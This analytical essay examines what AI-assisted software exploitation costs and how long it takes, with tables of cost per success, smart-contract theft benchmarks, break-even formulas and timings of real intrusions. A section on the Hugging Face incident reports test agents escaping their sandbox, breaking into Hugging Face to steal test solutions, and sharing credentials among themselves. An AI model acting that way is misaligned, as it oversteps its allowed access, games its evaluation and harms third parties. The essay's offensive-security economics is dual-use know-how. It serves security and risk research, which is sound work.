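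No one seems to have published what it costs to find, reproduce or exploit a software flaw with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. The closest figure is AISI's median of $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, but that is the cost of an attack through a whole simulated network.

### The prices on one basis

Where possible, the table converts the figures to total spending on the model divided by the number of successes. Spending includes failed runs but not human time. For V8, a success is a flaw that the model fully exploited at least once, and spending includes attempts on all the flaws it never exploited.

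| What the money bought | Model or system | Published figure | Cost per success, with failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding the main OpenBSD flaw | Mythos Preview | Under $50 for the winning run | Under $20,000 |
| Finding any flaw in OpenBSD | Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 in total | Under about $560, if there were 36 |
| Finding flaws in FFmpeg | Mythos Preview | About $10,000 in total | Unknown: no count of flaws |
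| Finding flaws in FFmpeg | depthfirst's agent | About $1,000 in total | About $48 |
| Scanning open-source projects | Revelio | $18 to $46 per project | Unknown |
| Finding and patching planted flaws | DARPA's finalists | About $152 per task | Unknown |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in new JavaScript packages | GPT-5-mini | $0.05, mostly on packages known to be vulnerable | About $0.65 |
| Finding and exploiting a FreeBSD flaw | Mythos Preview | None | Unknown |
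| Reproducing disclosed flaws | CVE-Genie | $2.77 per flaw | About $5.44, if failures cost the same |
| Exploiting disclosed flaws, largely in open-source software | Quantro's agents | $2.83 median | Unknown: no mean, and failures may be missing |
| Exploiting disclosed flaws from descriptions | GPT-4 | $8.80 | $8.80 |
| Hardest QuickJS exploit | GPT-5.2 | About $50 for the winning run | About $150 |
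| Exploiting disclosed Linux flaws | Mythos Preview | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 | Unknown: no total for the 40 attempts |
| Exploiting disclosed V8 flaws | Mythos Preview | About $220 per run | About $1,400, or $2,280 with nudges |
| Exploiting disclosed V8 flaws | GPT-5.5 in Codex | $14 per run on one flaw | About $1,540 or $3,075 |
| Any of these tasks | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | None | Unknown |

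## Setting the cost against what an attack earns

An attack is profitable only if it earns more than it costs, so a $20,000 exploit can be profitable even when a 65-cent one is not.

In a 2025 paper on making money from exploits, Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. An ordinary scanning tool found just over 300 for $1.50, and a language model found over 600 for roughly $60 to $100. They calculated that the model was still the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents and weeding out false matches cost nothing.

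Gains are harder to measure than costs. Researchers have estimated them from victims' losses, bug bounties, the prices brokers pay for exploits, and the money AI agents steal in simulations.

### Losses and broker prices

Victims' losses measure harm, which can be very different from the attacker's income. A company hit by ransomware loses business and pays for repairs, but the attacker earns nothing from either. Losses are a better measure of the attacker's gain when the goal is disruption. They are also hard to estimate for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, because the estimate depends on who uses the software and how an attack would affect them.

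Exploit brokers buy working exploits and resell them, often to governments. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites the broker Crowdfense's 2024 price list, which offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day and up to $3 million for one in Chrome. The roughly $1,400 that Mythos Preview cost per exploited V8 flaw looks tiny next to these prices.

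But Crowdfense wouldn't have paid $3 million for those exploits. The V8 flaws were already public and patched, and taking over V8 is only one step in taking over a computer through Chrome. According to Pesoli and colleagues, the highest prices are for exclusive exploits that work remotely and reliably, need no help from the user and are unlikely to be noticed. Reliability adds value because the buyer may get only one attempt, but a simple count of successes doesn't measure it. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for one V8 flaw, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time.

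Broker prices also depend on scarcity. If agents made these exploits plentiful, the price would probably fall, so multiplying today's price by the number of exploits an agent could write would overstate what the agent's owner would earn.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw to the people who can fix it. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, about as much as Crowdfense was offering for three iPhone zero-days.

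Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used real bounties to put a dollar value on agents' work. They rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws, with awards ranging from $10 to $30,485, and set three tasks for each flaw:

- **Detect:** The agent gets the code and has to find a flaw without being told where to look. It must write an exploit that works on the current version and fails on a patched one, which shows the testers which flaw it found. An exploit that crashes the server or damages its data also counts.
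- **Exploit:** The agent gets the details of one flaw and has to use it to produce a specified effect.
- **Patch:** The agent has to fix the flaw without breaking the rest of the software.

Eight agents, all using models that are now out of date, had up to three attempts at each task.

| Task | Best agent's success rate | Token cost, all eight agents | Bounties earned, all eight agents | Bounties earned, counting each once |
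| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 12.5% | $1,175 | $9,700 | $5,825 |
| Exploit | 67.5% | $384 | No price | No price |
| Patch | 90% | $624 | $69,508 | $14,794 |

OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model was the best agent at detection. It found 5 of the 40 flaws, worth $3,720, for about $123 in tokens. With the cheaper o4-mini model, Codex CLI patched 36 flaws, worth $14,422, for about $21.

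The last column of the table is more realistic, because a bounty program wouldn't pay eight times for the same report. Even so, the agents earned about $5 in detection bounties for every dollar of tokens. But every system in the benchmark was known to contain a flaw that somebody had paid for. A real bounty hunter would do worse, because they would also spend money searching systems with no such flaw, and time answering the company's questions, which can go on for months.

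Zhang and colleagues give no dollar value for Exploit, the task closest to a real attack, because bounty programs don't pay for it separately. The detection bounties don't show what an attacker could earn, because a bounty reflects what a flaw is worth to the defender. For example, one flaw let a user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete another organization's project. The flaw was worth fixing, but a thief would struggle to make money from it.

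A bounty can also be much smaller than an attacker's income, because the person who reports a flaw gets one reward, while an attacker can use the flaw against every system that has it. The gap is easiest to see with smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) assumes that a bounty is typically 10% of what a thief could take.

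### Stealing money in a simulation

A flaw in a smart contract can let an outsider withdraw the contract's funds directly. Testers can run an exploit on a private copy of the blockchain and count how much it steals, without guessing how an attacker would turn access into money.

In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or tricking people. An AI agent gets the contract's code, a copy of the blockchain from a chosen past moment, and up to 60 minutes to write an exploit. The exploit succeeds if it increases the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's own currency.

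Ten models had eight attempts at each contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. But many of the real thefts from these contracts had been discussed online before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been trained on some of the answers.

Xiao and colleagues therefore reported separate results for the 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after March 1, 2025, the knowledge cut-off they used for most of the models. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 had a later cut-off, so its score covers only the 20 contracts that attackers exploited after June 1. It exploited 13 of them, for $3.7 million. Gizmodo's early coverage used the March date for Opus 4.5 as well, and so credited it with exploiting half of the 34 contracts, for about $4.5 million.

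Attacks that count equally in a success rate can take very different amounts of money. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited a contract called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 looked for every pool that the flaw exposed, instead of draining just one. If it had stopped at $1.12 million, it would still have exploited 13 of 20 contracts, but its total would have been about $1.3 million instead of $3.7 million.

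However, a real thief might not get the money. *BACKRUNNER (2024)* describes a defensive bot that copies an attacker's exploit and takes the funds first. In tests on 54 past attacks, the bot produced a working copy for 38 and could have rescued $114 million. The agents in SCONE-bench also started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, which most thieves would have to borrow.

### Did the scan make a profit?

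The benchmark can't show whether an attack is profitable, because every contract in it is known to be vulnerable. A real attacker also has to pay for runs on contracts that turn out to be safe. To include that cost, Xiao and colleagues scanned contracts with no known flaws.

They started with 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on one blockchain, Binance Smart Chain, over six months. They kept those that issued a standard kind of token, had traded recently, had public source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849. In October 2025, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 each made one run on every contract, and both found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The figures for GPT-5, the cheaper model, are:

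cost per run = $3,476 / 2,849 = $1.22

cost per flaw = $3,476 / 2 = $1,738

revenue per flaw = $3,694 / 2 = $1,847

profit per flaw = $1,847 − $1,738 = $109

The total profit is $218, which would pay for less than an hour of the $500,000-a-year expert's time.

Two flaws are also too few to show that such scans make money. If flaws turn up independently at a steady rate, the 95% Poisson interval for the long-run average is 0.24 to 7.2 flaws per scan of this size. Dividing the scan's $3,476 cost by each end of that range gives a cost per flaw of about $480 to $14,400. At $1,847 in revenue per flaw, the attacker could be making about $1,370 on each one or losing about $12,500.

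The revenue is uncertain too. One flaw was in a function that was meant only to show users their rewards but also credited them with extra tokens. Exploiting it would have earned about $2,500 when the agents found it, or nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. An anonymous well-meaning hacker rescued those funds before anyone could steal them. The other flaw let anyone claim certain trading fees, and a real attacker used it to take about $1,000 four days after the agents found it.

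Xiao and colleagues describe the scan as a proof of concept that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible. The scan shows that agents can find new flaws worth roughly what the search costs. Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per flaw to fall as attackers filter targets better and agents need fewer tokens.

### The break-even base rate

The base rate is the share of targets that have an exploitable flaw. Call it b, and let p be the chance that a run on a vulnerable contract succeeds. With G for the gain from a success and C for the cost of a run, the expected profit per contract scanned is

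b × p × G − C

The attacker breaks even when this is zero, so the break-even base rate is

b = C / (p × G)

With C = $1.22 and G = $1,847, an agent that never misses a flaw breaks even if about one in 1,500 contracts is vulnerable. If it misses half of the flaws, about one in 760 must be vulnerable. GPT-5's profit was small because it succeeded on about one contract in 1,425, only slightly more often than the one in 1,500 needed to break even.

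Filtering helps by raising the base rate or the average gain among the remaining contracts. Without filters, running GPT-5 on all 9.4 million contracts would have cost about $11.5 million, much of it spent on contracts with nothing to steal.

Gervais and Zhou use a similar calculation to compare a thief with a bounty hunter. Both scan the same contracts at $3 each, one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, and each has an even chance of getting to the flaw first. If V is the amount at risk, the thief's expected profit per scan is

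0.001 × V / 2 − $3

The thief breaks even at V = $6,000, while the bounty hunter, who gets only 10% of V, needs $60,000. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 further scans, but the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for only about 3,300.

The thresholds are probably too low. Gervais and Zhou measured an average cost of $3.59 per run for OpenAI's o3-pro, the model they had in mind, which raises the thresholds to about $7,200 and $72,000. The calculation also assumes that a scan always finds the flaw, whereas o3-pro succeeded in only 54% of its runs on contracts known to be vulnerable. The tenfold gap remains if both sides have the same costs and skill, but the calculation leaves out the thief's risk of arrest and the cost of laundering the money.

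### A few contracts hold most of the money

The break-even base rate depends heavily on the gain, and an average gain can be misleading. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real smart-contract thefts. Among the 539 with a confirmed profit, the median theft was $49,000 but the mean was $2.1 million. The largest took $513 million, nearly half the total.

At $1.22 a run, an attacker breaks even with one success in about 40,000 contracts if they expect the median gain, or one in 1.7 million if they expect the mean. Neither figure applies to the scan by Xiao and colleagues, where the two flaws were worth much less.

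A few very large values make up most of the total, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. In SCONE-bench, two of the 19 recent contracts that agents exploited account for 92% of the $4.6 million. In the tests by Gervais and Zhou, one contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million in simulated revenue, also 92%.

A small scan is a poor guide to long-run profit because a few finds are worth far more than the rest. Two small finds are almost no evidence of how often a big one turns up. One $3.5 million find like FPC would have paid for about 1,000 scans the size of GPT-5's. An attacker could therefore lose money on nearly every scan and still make a large profit overall, or could give up before the first big find.

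#### What this does to the doubling times

Xiao and colleagues found that the simulated revenue of the best models doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. They prefer revenue to success rate as a measure because attackers care about money, not the number of flaws they find. But a trend in revenue can depend on one or two contracts.

Over the year, total revenue on the recent contracts rose from about $5,000 to $4.6 million, doubling roughly every 1.2 months. Without the two largest contracts, the final figure would be about $370,000. If neither of them contributed to the initial $5,000, the remaining revenue doubled roughly every 1.9 months. The success rate rose from 2% to 56%, doubling about every 2.5 months. All three measures show rapid progress, but the fastest, total revenue, depends most on which contracts happened to hold the most money.

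That is largely luck. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation between the complexity of a contract's code and the amount stolen, which seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held. If the richest contract is slightly too hard for one model but the next model can exploit it, revenue jumps even though the improvement in skill may be small. The published uncertainty band doesn't cover this, because it comes from resampling the models and their revenues, not the contracts.

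In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues updated the benchmark with just 12 exploits, all reported after January 1, 2026. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts within eight attempts each and earned $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. They estimate that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. They give the earlier doubling time as 1.1 months, although Xiao and colleagues had reported 1.3.

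The new trend is even more sensitive to individual cases because it is based on only 12 contracts. Only Mythos Preview exploited a contract called Makina, and only Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 exploited one called Truebit. The trend also can't continue for long on this set, because a model that has exploited every contract can earn more only by taking more from each. It couldn't continue for long in the real world either. If revenue started at $35 million and doubled every 0.7 months, it would take about eight months to pass $111 billion, the total that Gervais and Zhou give for money held in financial smart contracts.

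Huang and colleagues limit the effect of large thefts by also scoring each exploit as a share of what the real attacker took, capped at 100%. This score and total revenue can rank models in opposite orders. In their tests, GPT-5.4 averaged 43% of the real attackers' profits and took $25.3 million in total, while the open-weight model GLM-5.1 averaged 25% but took $35.0 million. The capped score is better for comparing skill because every contract counts equally, but it gives no credit for taking more than the original thief did. Total revenue is closer to what an attacker wants to know, but testers also need to publish the amount from each contract so that readers can see how much came from one or two lucky finds.

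## Timing an attack from start to compromise

An attack that would be profitable can still fail if it takes too long. Users may patch the software before the exploit is ready, or defenders may remove the intruder before any data is stolen. Assessing this risk requires measuring the attack's elapsed time, which depends heavily on when timing starts and stops.

### Which events start and stop the clock

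A headline such as BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* names neither event. Read alone, it could mean 72 minutes from the first contact with a company or from the first login, ending with control of one machine or with stolen data. Four measures are in common use:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to exploit | Somebody discloses the flaw, or a tester gives it to the agent | The exploit works |
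| Time to compromise | A stated event, such as first contact with the target | A stated degree of control, such as administrator access |
| Breakout time | The attacker gets into a first machine | The attacker reaches another machine |
| Human task time | A skilled person starts a task | The person finishes it |

Field reports often measure time to exploit up to the first known attack that uses the flaw. That attack may come long after somebody wrote a working exploit, so field figures aren't comparable with laboratory ones.

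Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. It matters to defenders because one compromised machine is much easier to deal with than a compromised network. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions at 98 minutes in 2021, 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025. It excludes the time spent getting into the first machine and everything after the intruder reaches the second.

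Human task time measures how long a person takes, so a model with a 14-hour time horizon may spend much less or much more than 14 hours on a task that takes a person 14 hours.

Tests also differ in the access they give the agent at the start. In AISI's older cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the agent starts with access to the network, whereas in Zero Energy it starts without a login. Times from the older ranges therefore can't be compared with times from Zero Energy.

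Microsoft reports that, in an attack on an AI service running in its cloud, credentials left the service 86 seconds after a malicious software package arrived inside it. This measurement has a clear start and end, and it excludes the time the attacker spent preparing the package and getting it installed.

### What an agent spends its time on

If a run has n rounds, and in each one the model spends g seconds generating a command and the agent waits w seconds for the result, the run takes

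T = n × (g + w)

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) timed agents as they wrote exploits for disclosed flaws. Claude Mythos Preview's successful runs averaged 54.7 minutes and 225.5 model calls, or about 15 seconds per call. The paper doesn't report how much of that time was spent generating and how much waiting, a split that determines how much a faster model would help.

Anthropic's fast mode for Fable 5.2 makes generation up to 2.5 times faster, at double the token price. If generation takes 12 of the 15 seconds, the maximum speedup would cut the average run to about 28 minutes. If generation takes only 3 of the 15 seconds, the run would still last 48 minutes.

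Generating text faster does not shorten the time needed to compile a large program, scan a network or wait for an employee to log in. A more skilled model may save more time than a faster one because it needs fewer rounds of generating text and waiting for results.

Adding agents speeds up the parts of an attack that can be divided among them. In a hypothetical attack that takes one agent ten hours, four hours go on searching code, which agents can share, and six go on steps that each need a password from the step before. Eight agents would finish in 6.5 hours, and a thousand would still need slightly more than six.

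An attacker can also run several agents on the same problem and keep the first success, as Heelan did with four. If a run is equally likely to succeed in every minute, four copies cut the expected wait to a quarter without raising the expected cost. But if every run needs at least an hour to succeed, adding copies can't bring the wait below an hour. Jorgensen and colleagues found that successful runs at a given task tend to use similar numbers of tokens, so running copies in parallel probably saves less time than the first calculation suggests.

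### Runs that end before they succeed

Testers often report the average time of the successful runs. This average underestimates how long an attack takes, because a time limit removes the slow runs. Statisticians call a run that was cut off "censored". The tester knows that success would have taken longer than the limit, but not how much longer, or whether the run would have succeeded at all.

A survival curve includes these runs without assuming how they would have ended. It shows the share of runs that haven't yet succeeded at each point. Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times, with a two-hour limit per run. Four runs succeed, two end after 30 minutes because a server crashes, and four are still going at the limit.

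| Minutes | Runs still going just before | What happens | Estimated share without success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 1 succeeds | 90% |
| 30 | 9 | 2 crash | 90% |
| 40 | 7 | 1 succeeds | 77% |
| 60 | 6 | 1 succeeds | 64% |
| 90 | 5 | 1 succeeds | 51% |
| 120 | 4 | 4 reach the limit | 51% |

Whenever d of the n runs still going succeed, the tester multiplies the previous share by

1 − d/n

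At 40 minutes, for example, one of the seven runs still going succeeds, so the estimated share of runs that have not yet succeeded falls from 90% to 90% × 6/7, or 77%. Crashed runs count toward n until they crash. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to account for patients who leave a trial early.

The four successful runs took 52.5 minutes on average. According to the curve, the agent has a 49% chance of succeeding within two hours, so its median time to success is longer than two hours. If every run stops at success or at two hours, the average run lasts 88 minutes, which is the area under the curve. Calculating the full average time to success requires an assumption about how long the four unfinished runs would have taken to succeed.

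The calculation changes if the two short runs ended because the agent gave up. If a server crash ended them, it's reasonable to assume that they would have gone like the others, because a crash has nothing to do with how hard the task is. But an agent that gives up has probably been making no progress. For an attacker who uses this agent as it is, the chance of success within two hours would then be 40% (four of ten runs) instead of 49%.

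An agent can also be wrong to give up, which is hard to detect if nobody knows whether the task is possible. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing ways of running agents on 21 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Mythos Preview had already fully exploited, so every task was known to be possible.

### Writing an exploit within two hours

ExploitGym has 898 tasks based on real, patched flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent starts with the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so the measured time excludes finding and reproducing the flaw. Timing stops when the agent obtains a secret that it can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. An AI judge then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw.

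Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task. The providers' safety filters were off, and so were the standard defenses that make flaws harder to exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks. Its successful runs averaged 54.7 minutes, and all its runs averaged 102.1 minutes.

The expected agent time per success works just like the expected cost per success:

102.1 minutes × 898 / 157 = 584 minutes

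That is 9.7 hours, more than ten times the average for the successful runs. The same calculation for some other models gives:

| Model | Successes | Mean time, successes only | Mean time, all runs | Agent time per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 54.7 minutes | 102.1 minutes | 9.7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 49.6 minutes | 69.8 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 51.1 minutes | 103.5 minutes | 28.7 hours |
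| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 18.1 minutes | 66.7 minutes | 67 hours |

For the same agent time, an attacker working through the whole task list would get about seven times as many exploits from Mythos Preview as from Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's successful runs were three times as fast as Mythos Preview's, but it solved only 15 tasks, which were probably among the easiest. GPT-5.5 used slightly less time per success than Mythos Preview because it abandoned many of its failed runs earlier. It cost an estimated $34.55 per run, or about $259 per success.

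These times combine easy and hard tasks, so they apply to an attacker who has a similar mix of flaws and moves on after two hours. They also exclude exploits that used some other flaw, though these would be just as useful to an attacker. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks when every route is counted, which lowers its time per success to 6.8 hours.

The two-hour limit held back Mythos Preview much more than Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues also ran both models with a six-hour limit. Opus 4.6 had nearly all of its successes within 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still gaining new ones well after two hours, with no clear sign of leveling off, so the 157 understates what it could do with more time.

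In the two-hour test, 24% of Mythos Preview's runs hit the time limit. The published averages imply that the runs that neither hit the limit nor succeeded by the intended route averaged about 109 minutes, so many must have ended just before the limit. If the agent ended those runs because it was running out of time, they are more like runs that were cut off than runs in which the agent gave up.

Attacks would also take longer against defended software. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard defenses turned on, Mythos Preview solved 45 of the 157 it had solved without them. If it could solve no other tasks with the defenses on, and its runs lasted as long as before, it would average about 34 hours of agent time per success.

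Single results can be far quicker. In an AISI report quoted by Slashdot, GPT-5.5 solved a difficult puzzle in 10 minutes and 22 seconds without human help, at a model cost of $1.73. The agent had to build a tool to decode a compiled program. AISI chose this run as an example, and the task involved no victim's network, so it shows how quickly an agent can do expert analysis rather than how quickly it can break in. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of the time on AISI's hardest class of puzzles.

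### Times from real intrusions

Unit 42, the research and response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*. Agents took less than 10 hours to get through the victim's defenses. The account starts with the breach of a public interface and ends with the attacker holding administrator credentials and running the victim's own AI services. A human chose the objectives and made the important decisions, and agents did the work between those decisions.

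Unit 42 estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks. The attack was at least 34 times as fast if that means 14 days of round-the-clock work, and at least 8 times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days. Part of the apparent speed advantage may come from agents working through the night, which a human team could also do in shifts.

Sygnia, another security company, investigated a lone attacker who took over a victim's cloud systems in 72 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* reports that this would have taken weeks without AI. The 72 hours ran from first access to broad control of the cloud environment, according to Elektrine's summary, *Sygnia*. The attacker used no zero-days or new malware.

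*AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) describes a faster intrusion, which took less than an hour. Researchers caught the agent at work after the exploitation stage, so this time may not include how long it took to get in.

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2026) says AI has compressed "the security cycle" from days to minutes. This figure can't be used as an attack time because the passage covers both attackers and defenders, and the sentence doesn't define when timing starts or stops. The headline of Coker's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) is narrower and does give a starting point, the break-in. In its account of the 86-second attack, Microsoft says hours or days are still the norm.

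#### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most detailed timings come from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym when some of them escaped the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the solutions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives times for the main events, and these produce very different answers to the question of how long the attack took:

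| Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents reach the internet | Agents take Hugging Face's source code | 5 days |
| Agents find working Hugging Face credentials | They run a first command on its servers | 30 hours 26 minutes |
| Agents read secrets from a Hugging Face server | They run a first command on its servers | 11 hours 29 minutes |
| Agents run a first command on its servers | They take source code | 32 hours 43 minutes |

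Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of machines in the company's server cluster. That is probably the most useful figure for a defender who watches only their own network. The five-day figure covers the time from escaping a test to stealing a company's code.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline from Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between July 9 and 13. This averages one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Hugging Face's account refers to "the agent", but OpenAI found that agents from separate test runs had been sharing credentials and methods on an improvised message board, so the average isn't the speed of a single agent. Some of the agents repeated work that others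 had already done.

Only some of the 17,600 actions were part of the break-in itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. About 4,900 actions, or 28%, came on the first two days, when the agents were escaping from the test environment and doing reconnaissance. The busiest day was July 11, with 7,677.

These agents were looking for answers to a test, and one of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A criminal with an ordinary model might be slower, but one who knew from the start which company to attack might save several days.

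### How much of the speed comes from AI

The Hugging Face case is the clearest evidence that agents can carry out a fast intrusion, because OpenAI has records of what its agents did. In the other cases, investigators had to infer what AI did. Unit 42 relied partly on the attacker's statement during ransom negotiations. It also found files and scripts of the kind that AI coding agents leave behind. These are good evidence that the attacker used AI, but not that AI saved two weeks.

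The estimates of how long a human would have taken are weaker still, because nobody attacked the same networks without AI for comparison. Security companies also choose which investigations to publish, and a fast attack makes a better story than a slow one. Unit 42 ends its account by promoting a service for defending against AI attacks.

Attackers were already getting faster before agents could run an intrusion. The average breakout time reported by CrowdStrike halved between 2021 and 2024, to 48 minutes. At that rate, it would have fallen to about 38 minutes in 2025. It fell to 29, so the earlier trend accounts for about half of that year's drop. New AI tools may explain some of the rest, but so could other changes.

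The time to compromise also depends on the victim's setup. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes attackers who gained full administrative access to a victim's cloud in under 72 hours by abusing the trust between a software-building service and the cloud platform. In the attack that Unit 42 investigated, the agents found passwords written into the company's code. Weaknesses like these would speed up any attacker. The 86-second theft could also be done without an agent, by an ordinary script inside the malicious package that collects and sends the credentials.

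Google's threat researchers concluded that generative AI hasn't yet given attackers breakthrough capabilities but does help them work faster and at higher volume, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *AI has turned cloud risk into a race*. The Unit 42 and Sygnia cases fit this conclusion, since the techniques were familiar. The Hugging Face intrusion fits it less well, because the agents found and used a previously unknown flaw while escaping the test environment.

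A controlled comparison of attack times would have people attack copies of the same network with and without AI agents, timing each attack between the same start and stop events. Until somebody does this for whole intrusions, a field report can establish how long an attack took, but any figure for the number of days AI saved is an estimate.

### Racing the defenders

An attack that takes half as long isn't necessarily more dangerous. With a disclosed flaw, the attacker has to finish the exploit before the target installs the patch. Suppose a company patches seven days after disclosure. An attacker who needs ten days to write an exploit is too late. A tenfold speedup, to one day, gives the attacker six days to use it. A further speedup of about 130-fold, to the median of 11 minutes that Quantro Security reported, adds almost one more day.

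Inside the network, the deadline is the time the defenders need to detect and remove the intruder. Speeding up a 10-hour attack to one hour lets it succeed if the defenders need six hours, but makes no difference if they need 24, because the slower attack would have succeeded too.

Working at full speed can also give an attacker away. Unit 42 advises defenders to look for bursts of requests and simultaneous logins, which human intruders rarely produce. An attacker who slows the agents down to avoid detection loses some of their speed advantage, and times measured on test ranges without defenders don't include that delay.

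Defenders' response time includes the time they take to act after an alert. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual network activity on June 27, before the Hugging Face break-in, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Another alert came at 12:03 on July 19, more than six days after the agents had taken Hugging Face's source code. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's own cloud.

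Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days earlier without knowing who was behind it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that it had already revoked the exposed credentials when OpenAI asked it to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with helping to detect the attack and with analyzing the logs in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

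## Measuring attacks on many targets at once

An attacker who can afford a hundred agents can send them all at one target, divide one large target among them, or give each agent its own target. People call all three arrangements parallelism, but each gives the attacker something different and needs its own measure:

| What the agents do | What to measure |
| --- | --- |
| All attempt the same task on the same target | Time to the first success |
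| Each searches a different part of one target | Distinct findings per dollar |
| Each attacks a different target | Successes per day, and human hours per target |

Reports often give the number of agents an attacker used. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers TrendAI's analysis of an operation that used 44 agents against targets in Japan. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who ran 12 agents against organizations in 11 countries. Those counts don't show which operation broke into more organizations or what a break-in cost.

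### Many runs at one target

To see what it costs to save time this way, take the agent that succeeds in 1% of runs at $1 a run, and suppose that every run lasts an hour. If the attacker starts k independent runs at a time, the pass@k formula gives the chance that a batch contains a success, so

expected number of batches = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^k)

| Copies at a time | Expected wait | Expected cost |
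| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 hours | $100 |
| 10 | 10.5 hours | $105 |
| 100 | 1.6 hours | $158 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | $1,000 |

Ten copies cut the wait by almost 90% and add only $5 to the cost. Running more copies adds little to the cost until their number approaches 1/p, which is 100 here. Beyond that, a batch usually contains several successes, and the attacker needs only one. With 1,000 copies, the attacker pays for about ten successes and still waits an hour.

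### When runs fail together

Like pass@k, this calculation breaks down if an agent has a blind spot that makes every copy fail on some targets.

Repeated runs show how common this is. Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times on each of 20 targets, and it succeeds in 20 of the 200 runs, a success rate of 10%. If every run had an independent 10% chance of success, the agent would get into about 13 of the 20 targets at least once. But if all the successes came from four targets, with five on each, the agent got into only those four, and more runs might never get it into the other 16.

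The tester can summarize this as the correlation between two runs on the same target. If p is the overall success rate and q is the share of same-target pairs in which both runs succeed, then

ρ = (q − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

The correlation ranges from 0, where runs on the same target share an outcome no more often than they would by chance, to 1, where they always share it. In the example, each of the four targets has 10 successful pairs out of 45, so q is 4.4% and ρ is about 0.38. Twenty targets give only a rough estimate, so the tester should also publish the number of successes on each target.

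Runs against a live system can also interfere with each other. One agent's failed logins may lock an account that another agent needs, or set off an alarm that leads defenders to cut off access for all of them. Tests that give every run a fresh copy of the target don't measure this interference.

### Dividing one target among many agents

When agents search the same software or network, they may find the same flaws. If a program has 50 flaws, and each finding costs $20 and is equally likely to be any of them, the first 50 findings will contain about 32 distinct flaws, at $31 per distinct flaw. The next 50 will add about 12 more, at $86 each. Some real flaws are easier to find than others, so repeats usually start sooner. Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a different file partly to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

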